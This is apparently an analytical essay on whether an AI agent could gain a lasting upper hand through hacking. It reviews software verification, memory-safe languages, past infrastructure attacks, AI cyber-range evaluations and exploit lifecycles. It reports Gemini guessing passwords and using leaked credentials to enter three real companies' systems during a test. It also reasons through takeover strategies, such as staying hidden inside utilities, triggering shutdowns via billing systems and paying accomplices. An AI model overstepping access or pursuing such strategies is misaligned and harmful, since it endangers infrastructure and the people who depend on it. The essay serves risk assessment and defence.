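The proof assumes that *n* is the true length of the list. If another part of the program supplies the wrong *n*, the program can read past the end even though the proof is valid. The specification also doesn't require the total to be correct. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the difficult part. A proof that the airline systems enforced the airline's rules would have succeeded, but passengers could still have reused tickets because the rules were wrong.

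A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can also introduce a flaw into a program whose code is correct. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) treats such errors as a threat to the guarantees proofs provide. Engineers can avoid this problem by proving properties of the machine instructions themselves. They still have to assume that the chip works as described, which Rowhammer and Spectre showed is not always true.

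Proofs about software also don't cover the people who maintain and use it. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a maintainer of liblzma, a widely used compression library, had hidden a back door in its release files. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports that AI agents proved 22 theorems about parts of the same library over 1,595 sessions. Those theorems concern accidental memory errors in the decoder, so they would not have exposed the back door. Flawless software wouldn't stop an employee from giving away a password either, and investigators trace only about a third of break-ins to software flaws.

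### From seL4 to 123 libraries

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. According to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, it took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) lists 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate of 435 lines of code per person-year, a system of ten million lines, such as OpenBSD, would take about 23,000 person-years to verify.

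In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed that AI had greatly reduced the effort needed to formally verify software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. This took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

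The team started from 239 small programs that developers had written to test these libraries with fuzzers. For each one, Claude had to prove that the program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. It found hundreds of bugs and had to patch them before it could complete the proofs. Some of the bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely reach. The team penalised patches so that Claude would not make a proof easy by removing most of the program.

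Within those limits, no input could cause a memory error, even one chosen by a superintelligence. But the limits are narrow. The proofs assume a RISC-V processor, while most servers and personal computers use x86 chips. They also exclude programs that do several things at once and programs that load shared components when they start, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The 123 libraries are the ones for which the proofs succeeded, and Anthropic is also publishing specifications that Claude could not prove.

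The most important limit is that each proof covers only what the test program does with the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library that returns a file in pieces. Its test requests one piece and then closes the file. The test never crashes, and a proof could show this for every input up to 64 megabytes. But an ordinary program that requests a second piece can make the library read past the end of the file.

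Lim and colleagues have written broader test programs for 29 libraries, intended to allow every legitimate use of each library. It is harder to prove things about these programs, and the researchers have published them as challenges for others.

Other limits are already starting to ease. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof of this kind for a complete x86 program running on Linux.

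### Languages that prevent memory errors

Programmers can get a weaker guarantee, with much less work, from the language they write in. In C, they have to keep track of where each piece of data ends and when the program has finished with it. Java and Python do this for them while the program runs. Rust does most of it beforehand, because its compiler rejects code that might misuse memory. A programmer can switch off some of these checks in sections marked "unsafe".

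Google has been moving Android, its phone operating system, towards Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, and that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of its vulnerabilities for the first time. Google found about a thousand times fewer memory flaws per line in its Rust code than in its C and C++ code. Its engineers may have chosen easier jobs for Rust, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

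Google achieved this without replacing most of the old code. According to an undated Android page, *Memory safety*, over 70% of the platform is written in memory-unsafe languages. This probably worked because people gradually find and fix the old flaws while developers add few new ones.

The lifetimes of flaws in other projects suggest how fast memory flaws could disappear if developers stopped adding them. If Android's developers had added none after 2019, and the existing ones had lasted four years on average, about 29% would have remained five years later. With Chromium's two-year average, 8% would have remained. Android's actual figure fell to less than 22% of its 2019 level, which is between the two estimates.

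These figures count only the flaws that people found, and they predate the surge in AI searching. Android's old code may still contain memory flaws that only a better searcher would notice. Rust also doesn't prevent other kinds of mistake, such as a missing permission check. If memory errors were under 20% of Android's flaws in 2025, removing them all would have left more than 80% of the flaws in place. Google's November 2026 updates fixed over 200 flaws (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), including one that let an attacker run programs on a phone without its owner doing anything.

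### Rewriting half a million lines in 11 days

AI has also made it much cheaper to translate old code into a safer language. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, kept having memory errors despite constant fuzzing. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, writes that he wanted to prevent these errors instead of fixing them one at a time (Bun, 2026). Up to 64 copies of Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer, into Rust.

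Translating Bun from Zig to Rust took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, according to *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026). Sumner estimated that three developers would have needed about a year. At the same 31 cents a line, translating OpenBSD's ten million lines would cost about $3 million.

Getting the new version ready for users took much longer. It passed all of the old tests, but the developers later found and fixed 19 things that had stopped working. About 4% of the code, or 27,000 lines, was in unsafe sections, where Rust's guarantees are weaker. Sumner had announced a release for 7 July. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the dates that followed. There was still no stable release in mid-August, although Anthropic was already using the new version in one of its products.

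Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the rewrite looking successful. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, blames Bun's troubles on poor code quality, but he created Zig and has the opposite interest. Whichever of them is right, a power company would need more than a passing test suite before replacing the software that runs its generators. AI has cut the time it takes to write software far more than the time it takes to test and install it.

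### Limiting what one flaw gives away

Engineers can also accept that some flaws will remain and limit what an attacker gains from each one. They isolate programs from one another and give each only the access it needs, a rule known as least privilege. At Equifax, attackers who broke into a complaints website found passwords that let them into other parts of the network. With better isolation, the same flaw might have exposed only the complaints.

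Isolation makes formal verification more useful, because engineers can concentrate on proving that the barriers hold. Suppose a system has a million lines of code and 1,000 evenly spread flaws, and a kernel the size of seL4 keeps its parts separate. The kernel's 8,700 lines would contain about nine of the flaws. If engineers remove those nine by verifying the kernel, an attacker can still use the other 991, but each gives access only to the part it is in and whatever that part is allowed to reach.

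Some programs need broad access to work. A bank's payment program has to be able to move money, so an attacker who controls it can move money too. People also make mistakes when deciding what each program is allowed to access. A very capable agent might combine several small flaws and permissions that look harmless separately, as Mythos Preview has reportedly done with low-severity flaws.

Disconnecting a machine from every network is a stronger barrier. No attacker, however intelligent, can send commands over a network to a machine that isn't connected to one. Someone would have to carry the attack in, perhaps unknowingly, on a contractor's laptop or a memory stick. But operators connect their machines for good reasons, such as monitoring a remote pumping station without sending someone there. Disconnected machines are also harder to update, so an attacker who does get in may find many old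 flaws.

### New code brings new flaws

AI now writes a lot of new software, and much of that code is insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) tested six leading AI models on 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. The models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. About two-thirds or more of that model's working solutions were therefore insecure.

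Ordinary AI-written code probably contains flaws less often than this, because Wu and colleagues built their tasks around places where a serious mistake is easy to make, and favoured the harder cases. The tasks are based on mistakes that human programmers had already made, so the results don't show that AI is worse than people. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that security benchmark studies typically have no matching human-written code for comparison.

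Other measurements vary widely because they count different things. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews an earlier benchmark in which researchers successfully attacked around half of the AI-written web applications that worked correctly. *Broken by Default* (2026) found flaws in 55.8% of the outputs of seven mostly older models. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports a study of 7,703 GitHub files that credited AI tools. Python was the worst-affected language, with a detectable weakness in 12.1% of its files. That figure is the closest of these to everyday use, but automated checks miss some flaws and report others that nobody could exploit.

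AI tools can also copy old mistakes into new code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compared AI agents' work on the same task with secure and insecure versions of similar code nearby. In real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average when the nearby code was insecure. Warning the agents about the existing code reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

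The amount of new code matters as much as its quality. Piirainen counted 15,800 changes to Bun from its automated account in one month, compared with 790 from Sumner. If AI halves the number of flaws per line but developers ship five times as much code, they add two and a half times as many flaws. They could avoid this by having AI prove properties of the new code before release, but only if they did so routinely.

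### How much of infrastructure is covered?

Formal proofs of security probably cover well under 1% of the code that infrastructure depends on, though any figure for infrastructure as a whole is a guess because operators seldom publish what their systems run. The October project gives a sense of the proofs' scale. OpenNET puts a typical test program at 18,000 machine instructions, so the 239 programs contain about 4.3 million. Even if each instruction counted as a whole line of code, that would be less than half the size of OpenBSD, and the proofs cover only certain uses of it.

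Memory-safe languages cover much more software. Banks and hospitals run a lot of business software written in Java and similar languages, so perhaps half or more of it already has this protection. The share is much lower in operating systems, network equipment and industrial controllers, where C and C++ are still common. If Android was still over 70% memory-unsafe after a determined effort by Google, 10% to 20% memory-safe code would be a generous guess for these systems.

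The 1% could grow quickly now that AI writes the proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes verifying small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk option that would still take a lot of resources. Verifying a few dozen well-chosen programs, such as those that isolate other programs from each other, could provide protection far out of proportion to their share of the code.

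Equipment already in service will change more slowly. Suppose industrial controllers last twenty years and operators replace an equal number each year. Even if every controller installed from today on had no exploitable flaws, three-quarters of those in use five years from now would still be the old kind, which an attacker could target.

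## What does a break-in achieve in the physical world?

An attacker who takes over a computer can do only what that computer can do. An office laptop holds documents and passwords, while a controller in a power station can open a circuit breaker. Operational technology is the security term for computers that run physical plant, such as power stations, pipelines and water works. Publicly known attacks have not done a great deal of physical damage, even though much of this equipment is old and some of it no longer gets patches.

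Six of the best-documented attacks show the range of what they have achieved:

| Attack | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | About 5 years | About 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges broken | Machines replaced within months |
| Ukrainian power cut, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power | 6 hours |
| Ukrainian power cut, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power | 75 minutes |
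| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine, many more abroad | Days to months, with some data lost for good |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | About a week | Main fuel pipeline to the East Coast shut | Restarted after 5 days |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | At least 9 months at the largest plant | Control equipment and data damaged | No interruption to electricity supply |

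The preparation times are rough. Investigators count from the first trace they can find, and an attacker may have been ready long before acting.

### A thousand centrifuges

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It targeted the plant at Natanz where Iran enriches uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iranian centrifuges often broke, but not usually in such numbers.

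The plant had about 9,000 centrifuges, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Inspectors' cameras recorded the broken ones being removed over six months and hundreds of new ones arriving (Warrick, *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack*). If the attack's only effect had been to cut Iran's capacity by a ninth for half a year, Iran would have lost about 20 days of production.

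The real loss was probably larger, because the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) reported that Iran also switched off many centrifuges that had not broken. Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) called the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suspected that the attack may even have helped Iran on balance. Any setback was temporary. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

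The political scientist Jon Lindsay takes Stuxnet as evidence that attacks of this kind are expensive. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), he argues that the complexity of building such a weapon makes attack harder, and defence more feasible, than people suppose. He also argues that these weapons help strong states a little and weak states hardly at all. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a later debate with Kello about whether the internet favours attackers, Lindsay cited a report that the Bush administration had authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That figure excluded the staff and equipment that the intelligence agencies already had. If all of the money had gone on Stuxnet, each broken centrifuge would have cost $300,000.

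Iran's defences were also poor. It had left default passwords in place and had not patched some publicly known flaws. The attackers still spent years on reconnaissance, and they designed Stuxnet to wear the centrifuges out instead of wrecking the plant all at once. Lindsay concludes that they were afraid of getting caught.

That fear accounts for a lot of the expense. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an estimate that more than half of the cost went on hiding the attack. An agent planning a single sudden strike would not need to stay hidden afterwards and could save some of that money. AI could also make the expert work much cheaper, but it would reduce the cost of testing less, because testing reportedly required real centrifuges. Stuxnet's cost is therefore a poor guide to what a very capable agent would spend on computer work, though a better one for physical work.

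### Power cuts that lasted hours

The Ukrainian attacks are the clearest cases of intruders turning off something that ordinary people depend on. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* reconstructs them from interviews in Ukraine and forensic reports. Sandworm, a group within Russian military intelligence, carried out both attacks.

In the first attack, Sandworm needed five months to get from the electricity companies' office computers to the systems that control the grid, and another 14 months to learn how to operate them. It disconnected about thirty substations on 23 December 2015. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. The outage affected less than 1% of the population and about 0.015% of the country's daily energy consumption. The attackers were lucky to get that far, since every company had detected them months earlier and done nothing.

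A year later the group cut power to part of Kyiv with a more advanced program. Maschmeyer puts the preparation at 31 months, including the 19 spent on the first attack. The new program could in theory have damaged equipment and caused outages lasting days, but much of it didn't work because the attackers had made a basic mistake. Staff again switched to manual control, this time within 75 minutes. The outage happened in the middle of the night, and Ukrainian newspapers hardly mentioned it.

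On 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than thirty Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. Intruders had been stealing data from the heat plant since March. The December attackers damaged equipment and erased data, and the farms lost contact with the grid's operators, but the electricity supply continued (SecurityWeek), as did the plant's heat supply.

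In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reported that the intruders had broken into a second heat plant, which serves 50,000 residents. They used a route that CERT Polska had not seen in any known incident, and its investigation took more than three months (CERT Polska (2026)). Human attackers can evidently still surprise defenders without help from an agent with superior cognition.

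Investigators disagree about who these attackers were. CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security firms ESET and Dragos blame Sandworm with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). If the firms are right, Sandworm's results were no more impressive than in the first Ukrainian power cut, despite ten more years of practice.

### Damage without touching the machinery

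NotPetya and the Colonial Pipeline attack caused far more disruption than the power cuts, and both did it through ordinary business computers.

Sandworm released NotPetya in June 2017 through a Ukrainian accounting program. It destroyed the data on every computer it reached. One expert who helped with the clean-up estimated that it had disabled 500,000 machines in Ukraine alone. It also spread to organisations in 65 countries, including Russia's own state oil company. Maschmeyer reports that it cut Ukraine's economic output for the year by about 0.5%. The shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling some 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and handled much of its business by hand in the meantime.

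The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021 got in with an old password. Within about a week they had locked the company's office computers and demanded a ransom. Investigators found no sign that they had reached the systems that control the pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Colonial shut the pipeline down itself, partly for fear that the attack would spread. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry. The company paid about $4.4 million, roughly half of which the government later recovered, and restarted the pipeline after five days.

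A week's work by a criminal gang therefore interrupted more of a country's energy supply than 31 months' work by a military intelligence service. The gang didn't need to understand pumps or valves, because the company's own staff turned them off. An agent that wanted to cause disruption might do better to attack billing systems and wait for managers to react, though it could not count on a shutdown. Another company might have kept pumping and sorted out the bills later.

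### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer explains the modest results by a "trilemma". Covert operations work by secretly misusing a system that somebody else built and can repair. That forces the attacker to trade three things against one another:

- Speed is the time from starting the operation to producing an effect.
- Intensity is how badly the attack affects each target and how many targets it affects.
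- Control is how far the attacker can direct the system and predict the results.

An attacker in a hurry does less reconnaissance and makes more mistakes. It has to get into more systems or more sensitive ones to do more damage, and somebody is more likely to notice it there. It has to study the target for longer or attack fewer targets to keep the effects under control. Maschmeyer thinks an attacker can maximise at most two of speed, damage and control, and that most operations end up too slow, too weak or too unreliable to change the balance of power.

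The neatest evidence comes from two Sandworm attacks, NotPetya and BadRabbit, that used largely the same code. The group spent six months on NotPetya and lost control of its spread. It started work on BadRabbit a few months before NotPetya and spent about 12 months on it. When the group released BadRabbit in October 2017, it could control the spread and the damage was reversible, but the attack reached about 200 targets and achieved nothing of note.

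The rest of the evidence supports the theory less clearly. Maschmeyer examined five operations by one country, four of them by one group, and none tested the effect of increasing speed alone. The 2016 power cut was the slowest of the five, yet the attackers had very little control and the effect was short. It fits the theory only if we count the damage they intended instead of the damage they did. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), Healey objected that the theory ignores several important factors. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that the trade-off applies wherever an operation depends on secret exploitation, and that such operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent.

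Maschmeyer's theory is that speed, destructiveness and control trade off against one another "all else equal", but a superior agent's skill would not be equal. The operations he compares were carried out by people of roughly constant skill, and several failed because of plain errors. In 2014 the attackers who tried to disrupt Ukraine's presidential election overlooked the election commission's backups. A Ukrainian expert described Sandworm's members as "just people" who "screwed it up at some point". An agent that made fewer errors could be faster, more destructive and better controlled than Sandworm all at once. It would still face the trade-off at its higher level of skill, because taking more time would still let it learn more and entering more systems would still expose it to more people.

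Maschmeyer expects the trilemma to remain, because AI would help attackers control large operations but also help defenders detect them. Lindsay (2025) argues in *Age of Deception* that success in secret operations depends less on sophisticated technology than on political context, and that hackers, like spies, need clandestine organisations behind them. An AI agent might need less of an organisation, since it could work with copies of itself instead of recruiting people who might talk.

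### When 8.5 million machines fail at once

None of the six attacks disabled a whole society's computers at once. An accident came closer on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers it protects and crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. This was a natural experiment in simultaneous failure, because the cause was unrelated to how the machines' owners had defended them.

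Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were disproportionate because CrowdStrike's customers include many large airlines, banks and hospitals. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some emergency call centres stopped working. The largest American companies had direct losses of $5.4 billion, by one estimate. But there were no widespread power or water failures, and most affected organisations were working normally again within days.

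CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not help the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes, the work took about 2.1 million hours in total. The repairs went quickly because the affected organisations all had staff who could start at once. About 44,000 people working eight hours a day would have finished in six days, which is roughly how long it took CrowdStrike to report that more than 97% of its Windows customers' machines were back online.

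An attacker would have done worse damage with the same access. The faulty update left the data intact, the supplier explained the repair within hours, and no second wave followed. NotPetya's victims had to rebuild their machines from scratch. If each of the 8.5 million machines hit by the faulty update had taken four hours to repair instead of 15 minutes, the same 44,000 people would have needed over three months to finish. So the accident is better treated as a minimum for the damage a hostile takeover of such a supplier could do.

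The accident also left operational technology mostly unaffected. The machines that failed were office computers, servers and check-in desks, so the accident is only weak evidence about what would happen if millions of industrial controllers failed together.

### Which obstacles would a smarter attacker remove?

Sandworm spent most of its 19 months of preparation learning how the electricity companies' systems worked. A more capable mind could do much of this study faster. Suppose an agent learned 100 times as quickly but could only halve the five months Sandworm took to reach the control systems, because it still had to wait for employees to make mistakes. Its preparation would take about two and a half months, which is about seven times faster than Sandworm's.

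Some knowledge is also hard to get remotely, however intelligent the agent is. Engineers alter a plant over the decades without updating the drawings, and a valve may stick in a way only the night shift knows about. An agent can infer some of this by watching sensor readings for long enough. To learn the rest, it would need someone on site or would have to experiment and risk detection.

The variety of equipment protects infrastructure as a whole more than it protects any one plant. Dragos judged that the technique from the 2016 attack would be very difficult to use on many sites at once, since each has its own layout and machines. For human attackers, preparing attacks on 100 plants takes about 100 times as much expert work as preparing an attack on one. An agent that could run thousands of copies of itself could study all 100 at the same time. This obstacle therefore depends on a shortage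 of experts, and AI could remove most of it without superior insight. Maschmeyer adds that industrial systems are becoming simpler and more standardised, which would help attackers cause physical effects on a large scale.

Superior cognition helps an attacker much less when staff can run the grid by hand. Twice in Ukraine, staff bypassed the computers and restored power manually, and a network attack cannot stop a person from closing a switch by hand. Attacking more companies at once does not necessarily slow the repairs, because each company has its own crews. But this protection lasts only as long as the grid keeps those crews and its hand-operated switches. The Ukrainian equipment dated from Soviet times, and a newer, more automated grid may have fewer people who know how to run it without computers.

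Repairs take much longer if the attack breaks equipment. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace, and utilities keep few spares. Engineers protect such equipment with physical safety devices, such as fuses and valves that open under pressure. A purely mechanical device works regardless of what the computers do, so intelligence doesn't help an attacker defeat it. But many safety devices are now computers themselves. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The plant shut down and nobody was hurt, but only because the intruders made a mistake that a more careful agent might have avoided.

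An agent could also pay people to go where it can't. That would get around several of these obstacles, but the agent would have to work at human speed and trust accomplices who might report it.

### AI agents on simulated networks and real ones

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far AI models can get through a whole attack without human help. It uses cyber ranges, which it describes as "controlled, simulated networks that mimic real-world systems". One range, The Last Ones, represents a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. Another, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system.

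In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in two of ten attempts, becoming the second model to do so after Claude Mythos Preview (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). At that point no model had completed the industrial range, Cooling Tower. Within weeks, by 13 May, Mythos had completed it in about three of ten attempts and the company network in six of ten (Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*). Three successes in ten could reflect a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and stronger models have come out since.

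A range differs from a live site in ways that mostly help the attacker. Its designers make sure there is a way through, which a real plant may not have. The model can fail and start again, usually without staff trying to throw it out. With a 30% chance of success per attempt and unlimited attempts, it would be certain to succeed eventually. If each failure at a real plant carried a 50% chance of being noticed and shut out for good, its overall chance would drop to about 46%. Winning on a range also means reaching a certain point in a simulation, without operators who take over by hand or undocumented valves that stick.

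The skills transfer to real computers. With permission, AISI had several models look for weaknesses in one of its own working systems. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data by combining five steps. According to AISI, the search cost under £150. The engineers could follow the route once they saw it but doubted that a routine review would have found it.

Google's Gemini unintentionally broke into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May 2026 (reported that September by Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The testing firm Irregular had asked the model to retrieve information from a fictional company, but the company shared its name with a real one, and Irregular had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. Gemini repeatedly guessed passwords in one case (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Google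 Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies*) and used login details left in a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it had identified the companies as real, and reportedly took no information (Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had been involved in similar incidents.

Live targets can therefore be easier than simulated ones, since designers of simulated targets would consider a publicly available password too easy a test. But the three break-ins required no new flaws or unusual intelligence, and Google has not said how many other real systems the model tried and failed to enter. The break-ins also went no further than company data, so they do not show whether an AI agent could have gone on to operate a machine.

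### Access that nobody has used

The table's six attacks all come from attackers who chose to act, and most of the states among them had reasons to hold back. It leaves out intruders who get in and wait. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The group had little interest in the information spies usually want, and the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

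Advance preparation is the main reason not to treat the modest record as the limit of what attackers can do. Maschmeyer measures speed from the start of an operation, but an attacker who prepares years ahead has already spent that time when the crisis comes, and can then act within hours. It can also hit many more companies at once than the three electricity suppliers that Sandworm hit in 2015. Nobody outside the group knows how much damage it could have done. It still takes much more work to get from a water company's office computers to control of its pumps, though the agencies warned that the group was in a position to go further at some victims.

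Volt Typhoon relied mostly on stolen passwords, known flaws in network equipment and the administrative tools it found on its victims' computers. The main difficulty was staying unnoticed, which gets harder with every network added. Suppose an intruder is inside 100 utilities and each has a 10% chance of noticing within a year. The chance that none of them notices is about 0.003%. If each utility's chance of noticing falls to 1%, the chance that none notices rises to 37%, and at 0.1% it is 90%. One discovery need not end the campaign, but the other 99 utilities could then learn what to look for. An agent with superior cognition would probably gain more from leaving fewer traces than from finding flaws that nobody else can find, since Volt Typhoon had little trouble getting in without such flaws.

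## Could hacking alone give one agent a lasting upper hand?

An intruder hidden in a hundred utilities gains no lasting advantage until it uses its access, which usually exposes the intruder. The claim that rivals cannot undo the agent's advantage therefore depends on how much the agent can gain before defenders and rivals respond.

### Damage, control and domination

Causing serious damage requires the least control. The attacker must reach many machines at about the same time, but only has to hold them long enough to wipe or break them. NotPetya did enormous damage even though its creators had lost control of where it spread.

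Control of a hacked system is hard to keep because the owners try to take it back. An agent running a power grid would have to keep giving orders while the staff tried to bypass it, and in Ukraine the staff succeeded within hours. An intruder can keep its access for years, as Volt Typhoon did, but only if it gives no orders that anyone would notice.

A decisive strategic advantage is one large enough for complete world domination. The agent would have to keep it even after every hacked system was repaired, equally capable rivals appeared, and armed forces tried to switch the agent off. It would need its own supply of energy and equipment, and people or machines to carry out its orders.

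Hendrycks and colleagues, who are among the people most worried about AI, distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its enemies without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which leaves rivals at its mercy. They place an AI cyberweapon that would suddenly destroy all of a country's critical infrastructure in the lower category, subnuclear dominance, because the victim could still launch its missiles. Missiles may not deter an AI agent that has no cities to lose and that nobody can locate. But the agent runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, so wrecking the power grid could harm it too.

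A long lead in a powerful weapon doesn't always bring domination either. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not take over the world. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post on Bostrom, one reader thought it could have done so by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. A third thought the United States would never have accepted a 50% risk of its own destruction, but that an AI indifferent to risk might.

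### How an exploit wears out

Using an exploit tends to make it less valuable. A victim notices something odd, investigators work out how the attacker got in, and the software's maker writes a patch. Other attackers study the attack or the patch and build their own version of the exploit, which they can use on any machine that still lacks the fix. This can happen without anyone finding the flaw independently, so these losses add to those from rediscovery.

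Victims can take a long time to notice an attack. In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time from entry to detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to Kutscher. For espionage it was 122 days. Intruders using one spying program, BRICKSTORM, stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly keep records of network activity for only 90 days, so a victim that finds such an intruder may no longer be able to tell how it got in, in which case the exploit remains secret.

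The 14-day median makes defenders look more alert than they are. It leaves out intruders nobody has found yet and includes ransomware gangs, who reveal themselves when they demand money. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of Mandiant's cases.

### From secret tool to public weapon

EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, went through all of these stages except the first. The NSA reportedly used it in secret for more than five years. In early 2017, after learning that someone had obtained its tools, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March. A month later the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

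On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded ransoms. English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June, Russia's Sandworm group used the same exploit in NotPetya. Criminals kept using it for years on machines whose owners had never installed the fix.

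EternalBlue is evidence both for and against a lasting advantage. The NSA kept this very powerful exploit to itself for years, and there is no public sign that any victim exposed it by noticing an attack. But within eleven weeks of its leak, two of America's adversaries had used it to cause worldwide damage. An AI agent without employees might find leaks easier to prevent, but anyone who copied the model would get all of its skills at once.

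An attacker can also reveal a tool just by using it. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group had been using versions of some other NSA tools about a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack.

Exploiting a flaw that someone else has found is now cheap. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that a freely downloadable model turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An agent that reveals a flaw by using it should therefore expect others to exploit the same flaw within days, at least where the fix is public.

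### A lead of six or seven months

An agent that keeps finding new flaws can replace the ones it loses for as long as it stays ahead of everyone else. One way to estimate how long that lead might last is to measure how long the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to catch up with the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Once an open-weight model matches the agent's skill, any government, company or criminal gang can have that skill too.

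*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measured this gap in October 2026 with an index that combines many cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Among closed models, GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GLM-5.3 was therefore about where the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. By October the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

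AISI's earlier study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, found a similar or slightly smaller gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI tested an older model, GLM-5.2, on different tasks, so the two results don't show that the gap widened between summer and October. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that another Chinese model did particularly badly at building exploits, the skill in which more capable models have shown the clearest advantage.

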